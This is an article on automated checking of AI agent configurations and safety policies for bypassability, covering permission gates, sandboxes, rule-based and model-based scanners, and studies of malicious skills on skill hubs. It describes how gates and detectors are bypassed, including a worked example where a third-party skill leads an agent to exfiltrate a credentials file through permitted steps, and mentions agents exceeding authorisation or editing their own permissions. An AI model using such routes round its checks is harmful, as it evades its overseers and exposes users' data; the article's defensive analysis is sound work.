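# Automated checking of AI system configurations and safety policies for bypassability

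## What bypassability means for an AI system's configuration

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file, running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or sending a request to a web service. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Because an agent can delete data, spend money or publish secrets, the people who deploy it limit what it may do. Its *configuration* is the set of permissions, sandbox settings, tool grants and instruction files that define those limits. Many deployments also have a *safety policy*, a rule in code or prose stating what the agent must not do or when it needs approval. A *checker* is a program that examines a configuration or policy and reports weaknesses. Its users want to know whether the settings permit something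 the owner meant to forbid.

Whether a configuration can be bypassed is a different question from whether someone can talk a model into misbehaving. Rashidi (2026) writes in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, that a perfectly well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing restricts its actions, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the software around it does not carry out its actions.

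### The layers that limit an agent

Much of the limiting happens at a *gate*, the component that allows, denies or escalates an action before the system carries it out. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual gate in agents that work through a terminal. The gate first checks a proposed command against a denylist and rejects any match, then checks it against an allowlist and runs any match without further checks. A command that matches neither list goes to the user or, in some newer designs, to a second model that acts as judge.

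Two other layers are MCP servers and skills. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and information. It can supply data and ready-made prompts as well as functions for the model to execute, so granting access to it lets in text along with capabilities. A *skill* is a reusable package that an agent loads for a task. It contains instructions for the model to follow and often scripts that the machine may run.

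| Layer | What it governs | What a checker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions the gate allows, denies or escalates | The rules, their order of precedence and their wildcards |
| Sandbox | Which files, processes and network addresses the agent's programs can reach | The declared folders, network rules and privileges |
| Tool and MCP grants | Which functions the agent can call, and with whose credentials | The list of servers, their tool descriptions and access rights; their code only where the owner has it |
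| Instruction files and skills | What the model takes as its instructions | The full text and any bundled scripts |
| Model-based filters | Which actions or content a second model stops | The filter's instructions and settings, though not its future decisions |
| Written policy | What the organisation permits | The prose, and any configured rules that carry it out |

These layers differ in how strictly they constrain the agent. A sandbox without a network connection stops a program from sending data regardless of what the model outputs. A line in an instruction file telling the agent never to open a certain file works only if the model follows it, unless a permission rule or sandbox setting also blocks access.

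### An example deployment

A company might have an agent that answers customers and does some work on the company's software. The agent is allowed to read one project folder, which contains a credentials file. It must not disclose the passwords and access keys in that file. It is allowed to send data to only one company host, a server at a fixed address. It loads one skill that a third party wrote. It needs a manager's approval for any refund above $100.

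Together, permission to read the folder and permission to send data to the host could let the contents of the credentials file leave the machine, even though none of the settings looks reckless on its own. The skill's author can also give the model instructions. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on facts outside the five settings.

### Bypass, and the three things to state first

The *protected property* is the outcome the configuration is meant to prevent, here the disclosure of the credentials file. A *bypass* is a way to cause that outcome while the system applies every configured rule as it normally does. A configuration is *bypassable* if at least one bypass exists under a stated threat model, which describes who or what might cause the harm and by what means.

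The definition excludes ordinary software faults because it requires that the rules work normally. Rashidi records one such fault in Claude Code, AI company Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had confirmed in a dialog that they trusted it. The vendor can patch a fault like that, but the patch doesn't remove a bypass, because a bypass involves no malfunction.

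In symbols, let $C$ be the configuration, $P$ the set of situations in which the forbidden outcome has happened, $A$ the attacker and $h$ the host, meaning the machine the agent runs on together with what it connects to. Then

$$\text{Bypassable}(C \mid P, A, h) \iff \exists\, s \in S_A:\ \text{admit}_C(s) \wedge \text{run}_h(s) \in P$$

Here $S_A$ contains every sequence of actions that the attacker can get the agent to propose, $\text{admit}_C(s)$ is true when the gate lets each step of $s$ through, and $\text{run}_h(s)$ is the situation after the host has carried out $s$. Chen and Lin distinguish admitting from running in the same way. In their formal treatment, a deny rule tests a command and its arguments as written, while an operation is a change in the host's state that is determined only by running the command.

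Of the four quantities on the left, only $C$ is in the files that a checker opens. The question "is this configuration secure?" doesn't specify the other three, and different choices for them give different answers for the same files.

The first step is to specify the protected property, because "must not disclose the credentials file" can mean several things. Disclosure might mean that the contents leave the machine, or that they reach someone outside the company. On a strict reading, it might include the model reading the file, since a model hosted by an outside provider receives whatever the agent reads. A configuration could prevent the second kind of disclosure and still permit the third.

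Whether a configuration can be bypassed also depends on the attacker's powers and knowledge, and a bypass can happen with no attacker at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is private. Someone may have planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic reports that it does not currently see in practice. A configuration that prevents honest mistakes may not stop someone who plans around it.

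Chen and Lin explicitly assume a strong attacker. Their adversary dictates the commands that the agent proposes and knows the entire gating policy, which is realistic because projects often keep these policies in the same repository as their source code. The adversary has no direct access to the machine's command line, since that would make the gate irrelevant. The threat model should also include the human approver, because if the manager in the example approves refund requests without reading them, escalation delays the requests but doesn't block any.

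Whether a configuration can be bypassed may depend on the host, even when the property and attacker stay fixed. Two machines with identical permission lists may have different programs installed, and the project folder on one of them may contain links that lead outside it. The permitted company host might store what it receives in a private archive, or it might run a service that shows uploads to outsiders. In the second case, sending the credentials there counts as disclosure under any interpretation.

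None of this is specific to AI. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) argued that the model of a secure system depends on the system's use, environment and threats. Anderson then chose one combination: users who write their own programs, a system open to people without clearance, data from unclassified to top secret, and a malicious user who already has legitimate access.

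The formula also shows why the two possible answers take such different amounts of work to prove. One sequence $s$ is enough to prove a configuration bypassable, but proving the opposite requires ruling out every sequence in $S_A$. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", hard to establish because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Anderson concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the first volume of the Air Force report, that when a "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, fails, one can state only that the system's security is unknown.

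### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

Anderson proposed designing a single point through which everything has to pass, instead of hunting for flaws one at a time. He called it the *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The reference monitor must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

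Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended when working on a user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson considered the record of successful break-ins enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof.

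An agent's gate descends from this idea, and the requirements still help find its weak places. The second survives as *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* list it among Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. A gate that inspects only shell commands does not meet this requirement if an MCP server offers a function that reads the same files, because the command rules don't apply to requests through the server. Designers sometimes leave a gap on purpose. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, but it does not review the agent's edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic justifies this by saying that users can review such edits through version control, which records each change to the project. This is reasonable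 for ordinary source code, but less so if the folder also holds files that determine what the agent may do next.

Tampering with an agent's gate may only require editing a settings file. Saltzer and Schroeder asked of a user, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" The answer depends on O'Hara's current rights, but also on whether O'Hara can change the rules for file X, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up the chain. A checker that reads an agent's current permission list but ignores who can write to it covers only the first of these conditions. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode treat an agent's attempt to modify its own permissions as something to block.

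Modern gates differ most from Anderson's reference monitor on his third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test completely. A permission list may be short enough to read in a minute, but its effect depends on every program that the permitted commands can start. A filter built on a language model is even further from meeting the requirement, since no existing analysis covers all the inputs it might receive.

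Saltzer and Schroeder's other relevant principle from 1975 is *fail-safe defaults*, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything nobody considered stays forbidden. An allowlist that refuses everything else follows this principle. A denylist reverses it by allowing anything not listed, which explains the fragility Chen and Lin found in real denylists. Many agents escalate anything on neither list to a person, which is fail-safe only if that person reads the request.

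### Why the automatic gate carries the weight

Anthropic reported in its post on auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the share at 97%.

A high approval rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which is stronger evidence because it shows that they can say no. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the later post. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding sessions, and in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the model that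 judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that it let through.

The company published these figures about its own product to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. But even if users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

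Users also weaken permission checks in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Auto mode disregards allow rules that it identifies as too broad, but Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

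So the protection in practice is roughly what the gate does without human help, which depends on how someone wrote the configuration. Researchers studying these systems have given that person little attention. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Automated checkers are meant to catch such mistakes, and they work in four ways.

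- **Matching rules:** the checker compares the configuration with a catalogue of known weaknesses, such as an over-broad wildcard or a missing network restriction.
- **Having a model read:** a language model goes through the settings, instruction files and skills and reports what looks dangerous or contradictory, including problems that no catalogue lists.
- **Proving:** the checker translates the policy into logic and hands it to a solver, a program that either finds a request that the policy wrongly allows or shows that, within the translation, none exists.
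- **Executing:** the checker runs the configured system in an isolated copy of its host, tries to bring about the forbidden outcome, and records whether it happened.

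## Checking configurations against rules for known weaknesses

Rule matching uses the fewest resources of the four methods. Each rule in the catalogue pairs a pattern with a reason for reporting it. For example, a rule might report excessive file access whenever a tool server can write to the whole disk. A *rule-based scanner* applies the rules by reading files, without ever starting the agent. Some products also have a language model read the same files.

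### From files to a verdict

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes Agent Audit, an open-source scanner for agents written in Python. It collects the files in a project, sorts them by type and sends them to four specialised scanners, which cover program code, exposed passwords and keys, MCP settings, and excessive privileges. If none of the four recognises a file, the project can pass without that file being checked.

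The next step is parsing, which turns the text of a file into names and values. Agent Audit parses nine formats of MCP settings from different products. After parsing, a rule can test a folder path as the value of a particular permission on a particular server. A scanner that treats the file as a string of characters can't distinguish that path from the same characters in a comment.

The third step is matching against rules. Agent Audit has 57, seven of which cover ordinary faults in MCP settings, such as overly broad file access, servers of unverified origin, a missing sandbox or missing authentication. Four more check for signs of tampering with a server or its tool descriptions, for example by comparing the current settings with an approved earlier version. Rules for program code can also trace data through a function and report a weakness if text from a user or a model can reach an operation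 that runs commands or queries a database. Agent Audit traces data only within a single function, so it cannot follow text that one function passes to another.

The scanner then grades each match by *severity*, which is how much harm the weakness could do, and *confidence*, which is how likely the match is to be a real weakness. In Agent Audit, a match inside a function that the agent can call as a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, and a match in ordinary code with 0.55. If the scanner recognises a step that cleans the input, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. A match that started at 0.90 then falls to 0.18, and the scanner hides everything below 0.30 as a probable false alarm. If the cleaning step is inadequate, this hides a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trial and did not derive them from a formal model.

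After grading, the scanner merges duplicates, since two rules may report the same line. It then compares the remaining findings with the severity at which the owner has chosen to fail the automated build. The owner can also exclude folders, switch off individual rules, or have the scanner report only what is new since an earlier scan. All of these choices affect what a pass means. If the scanner reports only new findings, for example, a project with twenty old weaknesses passes as long as nobody adds another.

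### The example deployment under a scanner

Suppose the company with the customer-service agent runs a scanner with rules like these. The scanner first finds, correctly, that the agent can read the whole project folder, that the folder contains a file matching the pattern for credentials, and that no deny rule excludes that file. The severity is high, so the scan fails, and the report lists the file, the permission and the rule.

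The scanner also reports an exposed access key in the third-party skill, which is a false alarm. The skill's documentation includes a made-up key, with the length and prefix of a real one, in its instructions for filling in a settings file. To avoid this mistake, Agent Audit discards strings that look too regular to be real keys and assigns lower confidence to matches from example files. However, a random-looking sample key in an ordinary document would still trigger the rule.

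The owner denies the agent's file-reading tool access to the credentials file and marks the sample key as harmless, and the next scan passes. But the skill also instructs the agent to attach a copy of the project folder to every fault report it sends to the company host. A script in the skill makes the copy without using the file-reading tool, so the new deny rule doesn't apply, and the credentials leave the machine through steps that are all permitted.

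The catalogue has no rule for this. The instruction is ordinary English, the script copies files, as many harmless scripts do, and the destination is on the allowlist.

### Four rules applied to 26,011 web policies

The evidence on how real configurations fare under such rules is older and much more extensive for web pages than for agents. Cross-site scripting is an attack that runs the attacker's script inside a page that visitors trust. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a setting that a site sends with its pages to restrict which scripts the browser will run, traditionally through an allowlist of domains. CSP is a second line of defence, so if a programming mistake lets an attacker insert text into a page, the policy should still prevent the attacker's script from running.

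In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) collected every policy from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They ran four automated checks on each of the 26,011 distinct policies, which came from about 1.7 million hosts.

Three of the checks need only the text of the policy. The fourth compares the allowlist with a catalogue of domains that host something an attacker could misuse. To build the catalogue, the researchers searched the index for addresses that return a script that the requester can partly control. They tested each address to confirm this, which left 194,908 domains. They added 101,330 domains that hosted AngularJS, a programming library that evaluates expressions in the text of a page.

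| Check | All 26,011 policies | 2,437 strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written into the page may run without a one-time token | 84.38% | none, by selection |
| Plug-ins unrestricted | 12.04% | 14.28% |
| Wildcard or whole protocol allowed, which admits any domain | 22.12% | none, by selection |
| Allowed domain with an unsafe endpoint | 75.81% | 41.65% |
| At least one of these | 94.72% | 51.05% |

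Weichselbaum and colleagues call a policy trivially bypassable if it fails any check, meaning that an attacker who can already insert markup into the page can also run their own script. Some of the 26,011 policies only recorded violations or served another purpose. Excluding them hardly changes the share that were trivially bypassable, which was 94.68% among the 22,425 policies that sites enforced against script attacks.

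Most policies failed because of obvious mistakes. The strict policies are more informative because their owners had avoided those mistakes, yet an attacker could still bypass half of them, usually through a domain on the allowlist. Of the 15 domains that sites most often allowed, 12 were enough on their own for an attacker to bypass the policy, and two more were enough if the policy also let scripts run text as code. The automated search found no bypass for the remaining domain. The median policy allowed 12 domains, and 94.8% of policies with that many were bypassable.

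The owners of those domains had no reason to remove the unsafe endpoints, which pose no direct risk to anyone, and many of the owners were third parties who might never have heard of CSP. The weakness appeared only when another site put the domain on its allowlist. In the notation of the previous section, it was a fact about the host $h$, and a rule could detect it only because Google could look it up in its copy of much of the web. Even so, the researchers regard their figures for unsafe allowlists as a lower bound, since many bypasses depend on the particular application and are hard to find automatically.

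Google's own engineers had the same problem with an allowlist policy they introduced for a Google Maps application in February 2015. They had to make five major changes to it that year to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long entries, and at least one still covered an unsafe endpoint. They replaced the list with a *nonce*, a random one-time token that the site attaches to each script it trusts and that an attacker can't guess. The safety of the policy then no longer depended on what else the allowed domains hosted.

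### CSP Evaluator

According to Google's *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (2016), CSP makes it easy to write policies that "appear to work, but offer no real security benefit". Google released a free checker, *CSP Evaluator*, to catch such policies. It parses a policy, applies rules drawn from the study, and lists each weakness with its severity. Google's security engineers use it on the company's own policies.

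Weichselbaum (2016), *Tests for CSP Evaluator Checks*, shows how the program's developers turned the findings into rules. It pairs short sample policies with the results the program should return. The program assigns high severity to a domain in the catalogue of known bypasses. It doesn't assume that unlisted domains are safe, so it warns of a possible problem of medium severity for those. An agent scanner could do the same with network destinations, though its users would then see a warning for nearly every one.

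Some of the rules take other settings into account. One domain in the tests is rated a possible problem, but the rating rises to high severity if the policy also lets scripts run text as code. Permission for scripts written into the page is a high-severity fault by itself. It is not a fault in newer browsers if the policy contains a nonce, because those browsers then ignore the permission, so a rule that searched only for the keyword that grants it would raise a false alarm.

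This distinction matters when measuring sites' progress since then. Web Almanac's *Security*, a chapter in a yearly survey of the web, found in 2025 that 92% of sites with a script rule in their policy used that keyword. About 20% used nonces, so the keyword may be harmless on some of the 92%. Report URI's *ten years of web security* (2026), from a company that sells CSP monitoring, found the keyword in only 46.8% of 170,057 policies, but that count includes policies with no script rule. On either count, a weakness that a free program can identify instantly remains common ten years after the program's release. Fewer than 1% of script rules had a nonce in the 2016 data, so nonces have become more common.

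*CSP Evaluator*'s documentation describes its built-in list as containing only popular bypasses and being "by no means complete". Products that adopt the tool's results can omit that caveat. Lighthouse, a tool for testing web pages, reports CSP Evaluator's findings to developers, and Chrome for Developers' *Ensure CSP is effective against XSS attacks* presents a short set of practices as the requirements for a "non-bypassable CSP". These practices, which include the switch to nonces, are good, but Weichselbaum and colleagues had already listed ways an attacker could still succeed against a nonce-based policy, for instance when the programming mistake is in a script that the site trusts.

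### What got past the rules

In *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale*, published four years after the Google study, Roth, Backes and Stock (2020) of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany examined policies that looked sound. They crawled the 10,000 most popular websites and found 2,076 with a policy, of which 965 restricted scripts. They called a policy sane if it restricted scripts, contained no general wildcard, did not allow an entire protocol, and did not permit scripts written into the page. Only 248 sites had a sane policy.

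Roth and colleagues then looked for a further class of weakness, which they call script gadgets. A gadget is a piece of legitimate code that turns harmless-looking page content into a running script. An attacker who can insert markup can load a library containing a gadget from a domain on the policy's allowed list, and the policy won't block it. They found such a domain in the policies of 29 sites. For each site, they simulated the programming mistake in a browser and checked whether their own code ran. It ran on 24, about one in ten of the sites with a sane policy.

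The class was new only relative to those four conditions. The Google study had already counted domains that hosted AngularJS, and CSP Evaluator's public list included some of them. Roth and colleagues added that list to their own data, and one Google domain from it, which their crawl had missed, accounted for at least 17 of the 24 successes. Because of that single entry, CSP Evaluator would probably have warned the owners of those sites, whereas the four conditions did not flag them.

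The five failures occurred because the program the researchers used to identify libraries had mistaken add-on modules for the full AngularJS library. Of 2,349 files they tested that the program had labelled as AngularJS, only 1,399 worked for the attack. A rule that checks only the label will therefore produce false alarms, which is why Roth and colleagues criticised the Google study for counting every domain with a matching file as a bypass.

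### How well Agent Audit did

Agent scanners have no equivalent of Google's index to use, and the tests of them are small. Zhang and colleagues assembled 22 sample projects with 42 vulnerabilities that experts had annotated. Some reproduce publicly reported flaws in agent software, some follow patterns from production code, and some are attacks on MCP settings. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 and raised six false alarms. Its recall (the share of real weaknesses that a checker flags) was 95%, and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 87%.

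The researchers ran two general-purpose code scanners on the same samples. Semgrep found 10 vulnerabilities and missed 32, while Bandit found 11 and missed 26. Neither raised a false alarm. Semgrep's figures add up to 42 and Bandit's to 37, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Much of the gap comes from what the catalogues contain. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in MCP settings, and neither general-purpose scanner found any of them. Agent Audit missed two vulnerabilities, one of them for the same reason, because its developers had planned a rule for privileged background processes but had not yet implemented it. The other was a password inside a text document.

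All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from its rules for MCP settings. It found all ten vulnerabilities in those settings, so if each produced one flag, only 10 of its 16 flags there were correct. That is a precision of about 63%, compared with 87% overall.

The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, which limits what the 95% can show. Three of the samples test for one tool server imitating another's tools, for tampered tool descriptions, and for settings that have drifted from an approved version, and Agent Audit has a rule for each. The result is good evidence that the rules work on weaknesses the team had in mind, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses the team never thought of. The scanner had achieved 100% recall and 98.5% precision on artificial test files. Its performance dropped on the more realistic samples, and would probably drop again on projects someone else chose.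 Zhang and colleagues also compared it only with general-purpose scanners. A comparison with scanners made for agents, which often disagree with one another about the same files, would have been a harder test.

### What rules do well, and three gaps

This method is fast enough for routine use. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of code in 0.87 seconds, so developers can run it on every change and block the ones that fail. The result changes only if the files or the rules change. Every flag comes with a rule that a person can read and dispute. Developers can also test the rules. Agent Audit has 1,323 small tests of its own code, which can reveal before release when a new rule breaks an old one.

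A catalogue contains only weaknesses that somebody has already recorded. New agent products bring new settings, and rules for them can only be written afterwards. CSP is a single web standard, and Google could study it with an index of the whole public web, yet the maintainers of the resulting list say it is incomplete. Agent configurations come in many formats that vendors can change at any time, so their catalogues are likely to lag further behind.

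Settings that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Roth and colleagues found an example in CSP. A site may allow a single script by its full address, and also allow a second domain that redirects visitors to any address they specify. After a redirect, browsers ignore the part of the rule that names the script, so the two entries together allow every script on the script's domain. The researchers generated plausible policies for 8,330 popular sites, and 1,654 of them were bypassable only through such a redirect. Developers can write a rule for a known pair, as CSP Evaluator's did for one domain and one permission. But nobody writes a rule for every combination, since even 40 settings form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

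The hardest gap to close is that the meaning of a setting depends on facts outside the files, such as what the company host does with the data it receives. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* makes a similar point about agents that delegate work to one another. A rule for a familiar coding mistake won't detect a broken chain of authorisation between them, because that requires knowing what each agent was supposed to do. AWS has a commercial interest in this point because it sells an AI-based scanner, but the limitation is real. A rule can confirm that the refund tool has an approval limit, but not that $100 is the right limit. That depends on what the company meant to prevent, which the configuration may not record.

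## Using a language model to review configurations

In the example deployment, the scanner missed a plain-English instruction to attach the project folder to every fault report. A person reading that instruction alongside the permission list might well remember that the folder contains a credentials file. A language model can also read the two together, and several vendors have added one to their scanners.

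Most of the evidence on how well language models review configurations concerns skills. Anyone can publish a skill on a *skill hub*, a website that other people install skills from, so the hubs need an automatic way to vet strangers' files.

### Matching words and reading them

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, illustrate the difficulty with a short invented skill that helps an agent publish software. One step under the heading "Workflow" tells the agent to push a release without confirmation. Nearly the same words appear in a bullet under the heading "Never", where they require confirmation. A table also describes an option that skips all prompts, but doesn't tell the agent to use it. A rule that searches for such phrases reports all of these lines, although only the "Workflow" step removes an approval.

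Rule-based scanners also often miss malicious instructions written as prose. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran two scanners on a collection of agent skills containing such instructions. The scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills with rules alone, and 96.8% and 64.5% with a language model switched on.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports an even wider gap. Its 100 labelled skills include 19 prompt injections. The malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged none of them, while a language model flagged all 19. The model also made no mistakes on the other 81 skills, but only 22 of the 100 were harmless. A reviewer that wrongly flags 13% of harmless skills would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 22 right.

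### How scanners combine rules and models

In the simplest arrangement, a model adds findings to those from the rules. Cisco's open-source skill-scanner puts a skill's files into one prompt and asks the model for findings, each with a severity. The scanner merges these with the findings from its rules and keeps the higher severity where two overlap. Any finding rated high or critical blocks the skill. The model can't delete a rule's finding or lower its severity, so all the rules' false alarms stay in the results.

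NVIDIA's SkillSpector also uses a model as a filter. Three model-based analysers look for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. Another model pass then compares every finding, including those from the rules, with the file and discards any that it can't confirm. According to the *SkillSpector* documentation, the scanner adds 50 points for each remaining critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. The recommendation changes to "do not install" at 51 points, so a single critical finding in a skill without scripts results in only a caution.

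Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar filter as an optional extra for skill-scanner.

Other detectors use an agent for the whole review. In AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, an agent opens the files and collects context, compares the skill's description with its code, and then checks its own findings for false alarms and duplicates. The score starts at 100 and loses points for each remaining finding. Another detector, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to check the files and the permissions they request. The agent then decides on a verdict without a fixed formula.

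### Six detectors on 1,477 skills

Yang and colleagues tested these four detectors and two that use only rules. Public hubs run four of the six, and the other two, skill-vetter and the rule-based skillscan-security, come from the community. The 1,477 test skills, 886 malicious and 591 benign, came from seven datasets. Two contain skills that people had published on hubs, and researchers constructed the other five. The abstract gives the total as 1,147, probably by mistake, since the dataset table and the results for every detector add up to 1,477.

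The researchers ran each model-based detector with three different *backend models*, the language models that read the configurations. They used Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results across the three.

| Detector | How it works | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
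| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Model adds findings | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Model adds and filters findings | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The lowest miss rate was 4.9%, for skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, which also blocked 17.8% of the benign skills. The best balance came from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, a combination no hub uses. It had a miss rate of 7.0% and blocked 6.3% of the benign skills.

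These rates depend heavily on which skills are tested. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had performed best earlier, but when Yang and colleagues tried it on a new dataset, it missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills.

The choice of backend can matter as much as the choice of detector. Yang and colleagues compare results by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

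F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. On MalWild, one of the two datasets of published skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. With DeepSeek-V4, it caught only about 9 of the 95 malicious skills. Across all seven datasets, the two versions scored 0.86 and 0.89, so someone who saw only the overall scores would think they were interchangeable.

MalWild is a hard test because even its benign skills look suspicious. Its creators had labelled all 157 skills malicious, but Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 and reclassified 34 as benign. A hub's difficult cases look like this too, though. Attacks stand out more in the constructed datasets, so results on those probably overstate how well the detectors work.

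A more expensive backend did not always produce better reviews. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter cost about 50 cents per skill and blocked 30.8% of the benign ones, compared with about a tenth of a cent and 6.3% with Qwen3.6.

### Different verdicts on the same file

Unlike a rule scanner, a model may return different results for the same files. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based detector three times with Qwen3.6. The F1 scores mostly stayed stable, but many individual verdicts changed between runs. On MalWild, verdicts varied for 64.3% of the skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector and 16.3% with skill-scanner.

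Part of the cause is *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its grading model without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and borderline items flipped between pass and fail across identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco's own measurements of skill-scanner, which changed its verdicts on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

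Cisco offers a voting mode that runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that a majority of runs report. This reduces false alarms, but it can also discard real weaknesses. If the model reports a weakness with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs will report it with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. When $p$ is 40%, the vote keeps the weakness only 35% of the time. Keeping every finding that appears in any of the three runs would catch it 78% of the time, but would also keep every false alarm.

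### Why malicious skills got through

Yang and colleagues read the reports and logs for the misses to find where each detection had failed. In about 84% of the misses by rules working alone, the rules had not detected the malicious part at all. In 64.3% to 90.4% of the misses by detectors with a model, depending on the detector, some stage had identified the malicious behaviour, but the detector then rated it too low or dismissed it.

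Skill-scanner is at the low end of that range, and the usual cause was a severity rating below the blocking level. Skill-vetter, at the high end, had detected the attack in 151 of its 167 misses. In 92 of them, it let the skill through because the files contained only instructions and no executable code. That is a poor reason, since an agent that loads a skill follows its instructions. AI-Infra-Guard classed 120 findings as outside its scope, including instructions to bias company valuations, which it labelled a compliance matter.

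These counts can include the same skill up to three times, once for each backend that missed it. The figure of about 70% for SkillSpector may also be somewhat high, because Yang and colleagues counted a finding as filtered out whenever the rules alone would have blocked the skill. A rule can block a malicious skill for a reason unrelated to the finding.

Even so, a model that detects more problems would not prevent most of these misses. Raising the severity of every finding wouldn't work well either, because benign skills produce the same findings. One skillscan-security rule, for undeclared network access, flags 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, so letting it block on its own would reject nearly a third of benign skills. An easier precaution for someone who reviews a handful of skills is to read the findings the detector dismissed, and its recorded reasons, before relying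 on a passing result.

### Lines that loosen human oversight

Sanko and Tian looked for *oversight-loosening directives*, which malware scanners aren't designed to find. They define these as lines that reduce human control over what the agent does, for example by telling it to act without asking, skip a safeguard or keep going when it would otherwise stop. Most such lines are there for convenience, but they can still remove the check that would have caught an agent's mistake or an attacker's planted instruction.

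The researchers collected 1.53 million distinct English skills from public GitHub repositories. They used 36 phrase patterns to find 1.37 million lines that might concern oversight. Sanko labelled 2,097 of these lines, either directly or by reviewing labels that a language model had proposed. Sanko and a model independently labelled a test set of 400 lines and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then trained a classifier on the other labelled lines and applied it to the whole collection.

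By this estimate, 5.8% of the skills contain at least one loosening directive. In the labelled sample, 70% of the directives applied unconditionally rather than only in limited settings such as automated tests. Skills that run shell code or install packages, where an unapproved action can do the most damage, had 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening directive as other skills with a similar amount of oversight language.

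The true share is probably higher than one in seventeen. The classifier detects only 61% of the loosening lines it is given, and Sanko and Tian estimate that their phrase list catches about a third of all such lines (with a margin of error from 14% to 75%).

They then ran two of the scanners from the six-detector study on the 400 test lines, 61 of which loosened oversight. They also gave GPT-5.4, the model the scanners used, their own definitions and asked it to classify each line.

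| Method | Loosening lines caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of 36 phrase patterns | 82% | 20% |
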